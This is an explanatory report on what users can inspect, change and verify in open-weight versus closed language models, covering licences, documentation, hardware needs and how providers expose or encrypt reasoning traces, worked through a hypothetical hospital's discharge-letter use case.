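# What users can inspect, change and verify in open-weight and closed language models

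## What model weights are and the ways a model can be supplied

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a set of notes or half a sentence, it produces words that are likely to follow. With enough training, it can produce translations, working software and medical summaries in this way. What a model does depends almost entirely on its weights, also called parameters, which are a very long list of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer, the organisation that trained it, publishes the weights for anyone to download. The weights of a closed model stay on the computers of its developer and a few partners, and everyone else uses the model through a service.

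The difference matters most to people who depend on a model for their work. Consider a hypothetical hospital that discharges 100 patients a day and wants a model to draft the letter to each patient's family doctor. The hospital signs these letters, and a wrong dose in one can harm a patient. Its managers need to know from any supplier what they can see of the model's reasoning, its internals and the data used to build it. They also need to know what they can change, including the model's usual behavior, its refusals and when a new version replaces it. Finally, they need to know what they can prove if a regulator asks which model wrote a letter and why.

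### From weights to words

A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, stored in a file that can be several hundred gigabytes, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The largest models are bigger. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese model has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Only about 104 billion of them are used at any one step, because each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Few individual weights mean anything on their own, so nobody can find a fact about penicillin, for example, by searching the file.

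Models process text as tokens, which are often parts of words. English text takes up roughly four tokens for every three words. Suppliers bill by the token. Suppose the notes from one hospital stay come to 6,000 tokens and the finished letter to 600. At 100 letters a day, the hospital sends the model 600,000 tokens and gets 60,000 back.

To write a letter, the software turns the notes into tokens and passes them through the model's layers, each of which multiplies and adds using its share of the weights. The intermediate numbers along the way are the activations. They differ for every text, while the weights stay the same. At the end comes a score, z, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

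p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If the only candidates were "daily" with a score of 3 and "weekly" with a score of 2, their probabilities would be 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. The software draws one token with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token, 600 times for the hospital's letter. Because the draw is random, the same weights can produce two different letters from the same notes, which makes it harder to check from outside which model a service is running.

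A reasoning model writes working text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. It generates the trace token by token and builds the answer on it. When writing a discharge letter, for example, the model can first list the drugs at admission and at discharge and find any that are missing from the second list. Users can often choose how much reasoning they pay for. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has separate entries for Claude Opus 4.6 with no thinking and with budgets of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 tokens. A supplier may show the trace raw, summarise it, encrypt it or hide it. Whether the trace reports what actually led to the answer is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness.

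Training can also resume after a model is finished. In fine-tuning, someone gives the model examples, such as past notes paired with good letters, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights so that the tokens of the good letter become more probable. Methods that need less computation, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leave the original weights unchanged and train a small correction that is added to them. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, adapting a model this way takes hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

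Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes it as putting millions of questions to one model and training a second on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models. Google's small Gemma models derive from its large Gemini, and Anthropic's Haiku derives from its Opus. A rival can try the same thing through a paid service without access to the weights, though terms of service often forbid it.

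### Five forms of supply

The table lists the ways a developer can supply a model, ordered from handing over the least of it to the most. A host here is a company that runs a model for others, and an API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model.

| Form of supply | Who holds the weights | Who runs the computation | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
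| Chat application | The developer or a host | The developer or a host | The wording of requests and a few preferences |
| API | The developer or a host | The developer or a host | Also the standing instructions, settings such as length (and sometimes temperature), and the software around the model |
| API with hosted fine-tuning | The developer or a host | The developer or a host | Also the model's behaviour, through extra training of the kinds on offer |
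| Downloadable weights | Anyone who downloads them | The user, or a host of the user's choice | Also the weights themselves, the safeguards and the date of any upgrade |
| Fully open release | Anyone who downloads them | The user, or a host of the user's choice | Also the training itself, with the original data and code to start from |

The company that runs a chat application decides which model answers and writes instructions that precede whatever the user types. It can also add safeguards, which block, reroute or alter requests it judges harmful or forbidden. A doctor who pastes notes into such an application to draft a letter gets little besides the letter. If the hospital uses an API instead, its own record system sends the notes and receives the draft, and the hospital writes the instructions and can keep them on file. The supplier may still apply its own safeguards.

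In hosted fine-tuning, the supplier trains a version of its model on the customer's data and keeps the new weights on its own machines. A hospital could upload 2,000 old letters, for example, and get drafts that sound more like its doctors. The hospital might easily mistake this for owning the model, but it cannot examine the new weights or take them when it leaves the supplier.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users who download a model's weights can run it privately, without sending data to its developer, and that the developer cannot later change or withdraw their copy. AISI adds that, for the same reason, the developer cannot monitor misuse, ban users or repair a weak safeguard in copies already downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also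 often train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A hospital that used such a model to write its letters would gain control over them but would also have to supervise the model itself.

Much of this depends on where the model runs, which the label "open-weight" doesn't specify. TechNode reported that Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its applications and API before publishing the weights. Amazon released Ergo in two forms at once, for rent on its Bedrock service and for download from Hugging Face, the main public library of model weights (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Independent companies also host models. For example, Epoch AI's records include Kimi K2.5 as run by a company called Fireworks.

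A hospital that rents an open-weight model from a host sends its notes to the host's computers and sees what the host chooses to return, much like any API customer. It also has to trust that the host is not serving a different or altered model without saying so, which is called model substitution. But because the weights are open, the hospital can move to another host, or download the weights and compare their output with the host's.

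### Open-weight and open source

People use "open source" loosely for any model they can download, but the term comes from software, where it has a fairly strict meaning. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) traces the term to the "four freedoms" of the free software movement: to run a program, to study and modify it, to pass on copies, and to pass on modified copies. These freedoms require the source code, the human-readable instructions from which programmers build the program.

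A model has no exact equivalent of source code. Weights are more like a compiled program, because they are the output of training and nobody can tell how training went by reading them. But people can modify weights quite effectively by fine-tuning, whereas a compiled program can seldom be modified effectively. It is therefore unclear what should count as a model's source.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, published a definition for AI in 2024. It keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and it requires the weights, the code for training and running the system, and information about the training data. Young calls training data a key element of the definition, but the definition requires only a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It accepts that a developer may be unable to share some of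 the data, such as medical records. A fully open model, as defined in the table, goes further because it comes with the data or full access to it. The licence also matters. Young recalls that the initiative refused to call Meta's first LLaMA model, whose terms ruled out commercial use, "open source".

Almost no prominent model meets this standard. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to understate how open the field is. Some models are fully open. The American institute AI2 publishes its OLMo models with their data, training code and evaluation methods, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything.

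The hospital has the model's weights, but without the training data it cannot find out whether the model learned from outdated treatment guidelines or whether the texts in that data under-represent some group of patients. It can only test the model for the effects of such problems.

### Who leads, and by how much

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are closed and American: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest of these, and the other main families are Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) named the same four developers in September. American companies also publish weights, including NVIDIA (Nemotron), Thinking Machines (Inkling), Reflection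 (Beam) and, since 1 December, Amazon.

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. They take an open-weight model's score, find the date on which a closed model first reached it, and count the days since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Fable 5.2 scores 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because the count continues until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the highest-scoring American open-weight model at 323, was 177 days behind.

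Epoch AI's broader index shows a similar result, with an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to May, when GPT-5.5 scored 158 on the index. The frontier has since moved, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a score of 174 for Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

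Open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on 70 short hacking tasks, but in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by its measure. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, uses a different measure and places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity estimate to other abilities.

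The shorter estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions. Amazon's launch figures fit this pattern. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Amazon (2026) reports scores of 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2 for Ergo, both ahead of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scores 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Outsiders cannot check a private test, and Amazon chose the tasks, but it had a strong incentive to choose ones that made the gap to Opus look small.

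None of these tests contains a discharge letter. RedMonk argues that most users need only a model that is good enough for the job, and that open-weight models became good enough for a great deal of work during 2026. That may well be true for the hospital, whose 6,000 tokens of notes are short by current standards. Mozilla reports a wide gap on much longer texts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41% when they must find several facts in a million tokens. The hospital could build a better test from a few hundred past stays in its own archive, with the names removed and the doctors' own letters for comparison. No developer has trained on this private benchmark.

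## Judging a release: licence, documentation and hardware

Testing a model on past hospital stays takes staff time, so it makes sense to rule out unsuitable models first. The licence determines what the hospital may do with the weights, the documentation shows how much the developer has disclosed about how it made them, and the model's size determines what hardware it needs. Someone can check all three in an afternoon without running the model.

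### The licence

The simplest licences come from ordinary software. The MIT licence is a few paragraphs long and lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the work, as long as copies carry the copyright notice. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash use it, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a comparison of Chinese developers' licences. Apache 2.0 is longer. It adds a licence to any patents the contributors hold in the work, and it requires anyone who passes on modified files to mark them as changed. Alibaba and Meta have each released a small model under it, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Under either licence, the hospital could fine-tune the model and sell a letter-writing service to its neighbours without asking permission.

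Developers attach more conditions to some of their largest models, mainly to collect money from the companies that host them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under a lightly altered MIT licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot dropped the MIT name and added a clause about hosts, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. He also credits the company with calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". The table compares the main terms.

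| Terms | Example | The hospital's own use | Hosting the model for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Free | Free |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer | Free | Free |
| Llama 4 Community License | Meta's Llama 4 | Free, but not for companies based in the EU | Free for companies with up to 700 million monthly users, which must display "Built with Llama" |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | Free, though large services must display the model's name | Separate agreement for companies with revenue above $20 million in 12 months |
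| Qwen3.8-Max licence | Alibaba's largest open model | Free | Separate agreement above $50 million; also covers coding and office assistants |
| Qwen Community License 1.0 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Free, though large services must display the model's name | Separate licence at any revenue; also covers coding and office assistants |

The $20 million revenue limit in the licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* counts all the income of a company and its affiliates, not just what they earn from Kimi. Huxiu explains that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from hosting models owes Moonshot nothing, while a cloud company with $10 billion in sales needs an agreement before it serves its first Kimi customer. The licence doesn't state a price. A Reuters report, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, cites a person familiar with the matter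 as saying that Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of revenue.

These clauses are not aimed at hospitals, but a hospital should still read the definitions. Both Moonshot and Alibaba exempt "internal use". A hospital can't safely rely on Moonshot's exemption for discharge letters, because the definition excludes any use that makes the model's outputs available to third parties, and the letters go to family doctors outside the hospital. The hospital doesn't need the exemption for the hosting clause, because it doesn't sell access to a model. It might need it for the display clause, which applies to commercial services with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A hospital with 3,000 discharges a month passes that figure once it earns about $6,700 per stay. A lawyer would have to decide whether hospital care is a commercial service for which the model "is used". If it is, the hospital only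 has to show the words "Kimi K3" on the screen where doctors review the drafts.

Sharing the model could cost the hospital more. If it fine-tunes Kimi K3 and lets nearby clinics send the model their own notes and instructions through an API, that looks like what Moonshot calls "Model as a Service", and the hospital would need an agreement if its revenue were high enough. The equivalent clause from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, also covers any "AI Work Assistant", meaning a product mainly for coding or office work. It excludes assistants that are a feature of another product, so a drafting button inside a patient-record system is probably not covered.

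If the hospital rents Kimi K3, the host needs the right to offer it. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that the new licence changes Moonshot's legal relationship with hosts around the world. Use through a host that Moonshot has certified is exempt from both the hosting and display clauses, so the hospital should ask for proof of certification. A large host without an agreement might have to withdraw the model at short notice.

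Licence terms also change quickly between versions. In April 2026 MiniMax, another Chinese developer, banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model without approval. Two months later, its licence for M3 allowed commercial use without approval for products earning up to $20 million a year. The licence for its video model H3 excludes users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea unless they get separate permission. The hospital should read the licence of the exact version it wants and keep a copy with the weights. It should also expect no compensation if the model gets a dose wrong, because Moonshot's licence disclaims any warranty for the software and its output, and MIT and Apache 2.0 disclaim warranties too.

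Closed services come with a contract for access instead of a licence to the weights. The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service, which includes trying to work out the model's hidden components from its responses. They also forbid customers to use it to develop competing models. Checking drafts for errors breaks neither rule. But suppose the hospital saves two years of letters from a closed model, about 73,000, and fine-tunes an open-weight model on them so it can stop paying for the service. This is distillation, and it is debatable whether a model that only writes discharge letters competes with a general one. The hospital could avoid the question by training on letters its doctors wrote themselves or by getting written permission.

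The ban on distillation is difficult to enforce. In a proposal quoted by Willison (2026), the analyst Ben Thompson calls stopping distillation "nearly impossible" because it only involves querying the API, and he wants American law to bar terms that forbid it. But a hospital that signs a contract can hardly plan on breaking it undetected. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences don't restrict what users do with a model's outputs.

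### The documentation

A permissive licence can come with almost no information about the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, using a list of indicators, each with a definition and an example of an adequate disclosure. Thirty-four indicators cover how the model is made. For instance, developers should name their five main sources for each kind of training data, such as public web pages, licensed material and text from other models. The rest cover the model itself, including its tests and risks, and what happens after release.

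The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Most of these submitted their own reports. For six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, the team collected the information itself. AI agents helped with the search, and a person reviewed each finding. Companies could then clarify their practices before the scores were final.

The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, since the team rewrote many indicators and added companies that had never taken part. But some developers became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computation and energy it used for training. It withheld both figures in 2025, although it still had one of the highest scores. Meta's score fell by 29 points, about half its total.

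Open weights were a poor guide to openness about anything else. IBM, which publishes its weights, scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the three most influential open-weight developers in the index, averaged 30. The closed developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged about 40, going by the group averages that Wan and colleagues report. A hospital that chose DeepSeek over Anthropic in 2025 hoping to learn more about how its model was made could well have been disappointed.

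Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably better, so the index partly measures willingness to report. It also gives points for things like energy use, which have no bearing on whether a letter is correct. Its 13 companies do not include Moonshot or Z.ai, and it predates the models of late 2026. Rather than rely on the scores, the hospital would do better to use the indicators as a checklist for the model it is considering, starting with data sources, languages and test methods. No developer in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores.

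Alibaba's largest open release comes with a model card, a page of documentation that gives the number of layers, the number of sub-networks and results on more than two dozen benchmarks. Qwen says only that training had a "pre-training" and a "post-training" stage. The benchmark scores are for a different product, Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba hosts. That version accepts images and can answer without reasoning first, while the downloadable version reads only text and always writes a reasoning trace. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Qwen3.8-Max scores 60.2 against 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The hospital can't assume that the weights it downloads would do as well, and it would need another way to read scanned notes.

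Access to the training data lets users make checks that no model card can replace. AI2's OLMoTrace, a tool for its fully open OLMo models, finds long passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. Suppose a hospital's model drafts a letter telling a patient to stop a blood thinner five days before an operation. The hospital can establish from the weights alone that the model tends to give this advice, but it needs the training data to look for the advice in a current guideline, a withdrawn one or a patients' forum. It can also count how often an old dose appears beside the new one in the data, or search for a medical benchmark's questions to see whether the model was trained on them.

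A match doesn't prove that a particular document caused the answer, since the same advice may appear in thousands of places in the training data. The tool also misses paraphrased advice, and no hospital could search trillions of tokens for every possible medical error. The practical benefit of open data is that outside researchers can do some of this work and publish what they find. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that without the data, researchers can't audit how fairly a model represents different populations or study how its training shaped its assumptions. Landay wants universities to build fully open models and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about auditing holds regardless.

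Fully open models are usually weaker. The largest OLMo 3 model, released in late 2025, has 32 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. This may not matter to a hospital that only needs competent letters, so a fully open model is worth including in its test.

### The hardware

To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in the fast memory of graphics cards. A common data-centre card has 80 gigabytes. The minimum is easy to work out:

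memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often train with 16 bits per weight and then store the weights with fewer, which is called quantization. Using 4 bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size but reduces precision somewhat, because 4 bits can represent only 16 different values. The table applies the formula at 4 bits.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte cards, at least |
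|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 15 |
| Reflection's Beam | 501 billion | 250 GB | 4 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |

Real files are larger. SemiAnalysis, which tracks AI hardware performance, lists Kimi K3 in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that stores an extra 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights. This brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1,490 gigabytes, or 19 cards. Developers also tend to keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, vLLM's guide to running Alibaba's model with its software, describes a file of about 1,450 gigabytes, a fifth more than the simple sum. Cards usually come eight to a server, so either model would need three servers.

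Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Its layers contain 896 sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks 16 of them for each token (two more are always active). This saves computation. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, so it does roughly one twenty-seventh of the arithmetic that using all of them would take.

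Using only some of the experts for each token saves no memory, because the next token may need different ones. If the router chose at random, the chance that a given expert in a layer went unused through a 600-token letter would be (1 − 16/896)^600, or about 1 in 50,000. Real routers choose some experts more often than others, but over a whole letter the model still uses a large share of them. Fetching experts from a disk as needed would be far too slow. At 4 bits, 104 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes, which a fast drive reads in about seven seconds. If the software had to fetch them all for every token, one letter would take over an hour, and the hospital needs 100 letters a day.

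The cards also need working memory for each text in progress, because the software keeps some of the activations from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In vLLM's example, 70 gibibytes (about 75 gigabytes) is enough for 25 simultaneous requests of 262,144 tokens each, or 506 requests of about 9,000. A discharge letter, with 6,000 tokens of notes, 600 of text and some reasoning, is close to the shorter length. A machine large enough to hold the model could draft five days' letters at once and then be idle, so working memory would hardly limit the hospital.

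That makes it expensive for the hospital to run its own very large model for such a small job. Even if cards cost only $2 an hour to rent, 24 of them would cost $1,152 a day. When Kimi K3 came out, Willison found seven companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at $3 per million input tokens. At that price, the hospital's 600,000 tokens of notes would cost $1.80 a day. The letters and reasoning traces would cost extra, but far less than the difference.

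Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to fit on one card. At 16 bits it takes up 54 gigabytes, which leaves room for letters, although Qwen's own example spreads it over four cards to handle much longer texts. It may also perform well enough. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model's August score was one point behind those of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. (The score of 337 given earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro is on a different scale.) A general index can hide weaknesses in medicine, but a gap this small is a good reason to try the small model first.

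The hospital could start by running Qwen3.8-27B or Muse Glimmer on a single card of its own, which keeps the notes in the building. Both models have an Apache 2.0 licence. If the drafts miss too many drug changes, the hospital could try a model of Beam's size, which would still fit in one server. Renting from a host becomes the realistic choice if only the largest models pass the test, or if the hospital has nobody to look after a server. It would then need permission to send patients' notes to the host, and would have to trust or test that the host runs the model it advertises. Prices can also rise sharply. On 13 August, according to Huxiu, DeepSeek raised its peak price for V4-Pro's output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. It released the updated weights under the MIT licence the same day, so customers could look for another host.

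## What each supplier shows of a model's reasoning

Even a model that passes the hospital's test will sometimes draft a bad letter, and the hospital will have to find out why. Suppose a patient came in taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The surgeon paused it for a procedure, and nobody wrote down when to restart it. The model's draft lists warfarin among the drugs the patient no longer takes, an error that could lead to a stroke. The hospital would naturally look for the cause in the model's reasoning trace, but whether it can read the trace depends on who runs the model.

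### On the hospital's own machine

If the hospital runs a small open-weight model on its own graphics card, it needs a program to serve the model, such as LightLLM, one of several free options. According to LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a single command starts the program. The command specifies the weights folder and a parser, a small routine that separates the reasoning from the answer.

When a request arrives, the program joins the hospital's instructions and the patient's notes into one text. The model continues that text in a single stream, writing its reasoning trace, a marker that closes the reasoning, and then the letter. In an example from a copy of DeepSeek V4's technical notes on Hugging Face, the user asks what 2 + 2 is, and the model writes "Simple arithmetic.", the closing marker and then "2 + 2 = 4." The parser puts the reasoning and the answer in separate fields.

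The parser has to suit the model. Some versions of DeepSeek-R1 leave out the marker that opens the reasoning, and the V4 parser doesn't repair malformed output. A parsing mistake could put reasoning into a letter or cut off the letter's first lines, so the hospital should also save the raw stream. If each trace runs to 2,000 tokens, or about 9 kilobytes of plain text, a year's traces for 36,500 letters would take up only about 330 megabytes.

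In the warfarin case, a programmer might find a line in the trace such as "held on day 2, no restart order, so list as stopped". The programmer could then tell the model to treat a paused drug with no restart order as a question for the doctor, and run the same notes again. The programmer could also cut the trace off before that line, write a different one and let the model continue. If the letter stayed the same, the line probably wasn't the cause, since traces don't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

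The model can also stop partway and output a tool call, which here is a request for information such as the latest blood test. The hospital's software looks up the result, adds it to the text and sends everything back. The model then resumes with its earlier reasoning still in its input.

A host that runs the same weights gets the same stream and decides whether to pass on the trace. DeepSeek's own service passes it on as readable text in a field next to the answer, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*. In a sample exchange about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, the user can read in the trace that the model must look up the date first. If a request includes tools, the customer's software has to return the trace with every later request, or the service rejects that request. Anyone can download Meta's Muse Glimmer and read whatever reasoning it writes, regardless of what Meta shows in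 its own applications.

### Through a closed service

If the hospital sends the same notes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model writes its trace on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI does not expose the raw trace. The hospital receives the letter and a count of the reasoning tokens, which it pays for. Its software can request a summary of the reasoning, although for the latest models the hospital may first have to verify its identity. OpenAI's sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" is mostly about tone, with the model planning to keep the answer brief and perhaps add a hint of the city's charm. A summary like that would not help the hospital much in checking the model's reasoning about warfarin.

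If the model requests a blood test, it needs its earlier reasoning when the result arrives. OpenAI can store the conversation, so that the hospital's software only has to refer to it. If the hospital has told OpenAI to store nothing, the response includes the reasoning, encrypted so that only OpenAI can read it. The hospital's software keeps the encrypted reasoning and sends it back with the test result.

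According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each response can contain a "thinking block" with a text field and a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. On the newer Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, no setting returns the raw reasoning. The text field is empty unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes.

The hospital can't get around this by telling the model to include its reasoning in the letter. Anthropic warns that the service might refuse the request as "reasoning extraction". Since September, Anthropic has charged for these refusals even when the model has written nothing, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The hospital can't edit the reasoning either, because the service ignores any text typed into an empty thinking field.

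Google returns only the answer by default. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, explains how to turn on summaries of the reasoning and says that every reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the signature to a video game "save state". After a tool call, Gemini 3 models reject the request if the customer's software doesn't return a required signature.

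xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also encrypts its models' reasoning. Grok 4.7 returns the encrypted block with every response from xAI's main API, according to xAI's *Model Capabilities*.

| Where the model runs | What the user can read | What the software sends back |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own machine | The full trace | Plain text |
| DeepSeek's service | The full trace | Plain text, required if the request includes tools |
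| OpenAI | A summary on request | An encrypted block or a reference to a stored conversation |
| Anthropic | A summary on request | An encrypted block |
| Google (Gemini 3) | A summary on request | An encrypted signature or a reference to a stored conversation |
| xAI (Grok 4.7) | The number of reasoning tokens | An encrypted block |

Reasoning summaries are sometimes missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users of the o3 model reported that they often got no summary when they asked for one. According to a reply giving the company's internal view, this was "known and expected" under certain conditions, especially when a request included tools. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer reported that summaries from Gemini 3 Pro had suddenly stopped for one type of request but not for another. These complaints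 concern older models, and OpenAI's reply mentioned an improved system for GPT-5. A hospital that wants summaries for its records should still have its software raise an alert when one is missing.

### How traces came to be hidden

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and showed its full reasoning to anyone who used the chat application. For a few months, some closed developers also showed full reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models released in May returned a summary (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026). Google also replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries that May.

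According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, customers who wanted the complete reasoning of Claude 4 models could at first contact their account team. Anthropic then narrowed access during 2026. In March, it let customers omit the summary so that answers would start sooner, and it later left the summary field empty by default. Claude Fable 5, released in June, never returned its raw reasoning, and Anthropic introduced the refusals for reasoning extraction with that model. In September, the company also began to restrict how customers could use the encrypted blocks.

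### Preserved thinking

Anthropic calls these restrictions preserved thinking. Whenever a customer's software returns a thinking block, the API checks that the system prompt (the customer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when the model wrote the block. If any of them has changed, the API returns an error. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, customers can instead choose to have the API drop the affected blocks. The request then goes through, and the response lists the dropped blocks, but the model answers without that reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of output tokens.

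Suppose a doctor pastes the wrong patient's blood results into the conversation, and the model reasons about them before anyone notices. The hospital's software deletes the message, and every thinking block after it now fails the check. Anthropic's technical page *Preserved thinking* tells customers who remove personal data to remove all later thinking blocks too. This is sensible because those blocks may contain the wrong patient's results in a form the hospital can't search, but the model also loses its reasoning about the right patient.

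OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2. If a customer inserts or edits something earlier in the conversation, OpenAI removes the reasoning that came after it and reports why, without returning an error. Deleting a whole message alone does not trigger this removal. In the example, the model could therefore keep using encrypted reasoning about the wrong patient's blood unless the hospital's software also removed that reasoning.

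The date on which a customer opened its account determines which Claude models apply the check to it.

| Claude model | Accounts created before 31 August 2026 | Accounts created since | Who can use a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Checked | Checked | Only the creating account and linked ones |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Not checked | Checked | Only the creating account and linked ones |
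| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Not checked | Checked | Other accounts too |

These rules also apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Users of Claude.ai or Claude Code don't need to change anything, because those products handle the blocks for them.

The last column matters if the hospital changes accounts. Anthropic automatically links accounts within one parent organisation, so two of its departments can share a conversation. If an unlinked account sends a reasoning block, the API drops it without an error, and the next answer may be slower and use more tokens. Switching models can have the same effect. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read blocks from either model, so a conversation that moves from one of them to Opus 5.5 continues without the earlier reasoning.

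Many programs edit earlier messages for good reasons, and their owners now have to rebuild those programs. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists common causes of the error, and Anthropic offers alternatives to most of these practices.

| What the software used to do | What it can do now |
|---|---|
| Summarise old messages itself to save space | Have Anthropic's servers write the summary |
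| Insert a reminder and delete it later | Send a reminder that expires at the next user message |
| Change the list of tools | Add or remove tools through a separate message |
| Rewrite the standing instructions | Add a new instruction and leave the old ones in place |
| Delete secrets or personal data | Delete them and all later thinking blocks |

Some of these replacements are still in beta, and not every cloud offers them all. If a conversation has already failed, sending it again produces the same error even after a programmer has fixed the software, because the edit is still in the stored history. The customer has to let the API drop the invalid blocks or remove them by hand.

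None of this affects the hospital while each letter is a single request, because there is nothing to send back. It becomes a burden if doctors revise letters in conversation, or if the model looks up many test results while writing one. The hospital also can't treat its stored encrypted blocks as an archive, because it can't read them and may not be able to use them after it changes accounts or Anthropic retires the models that can process them.

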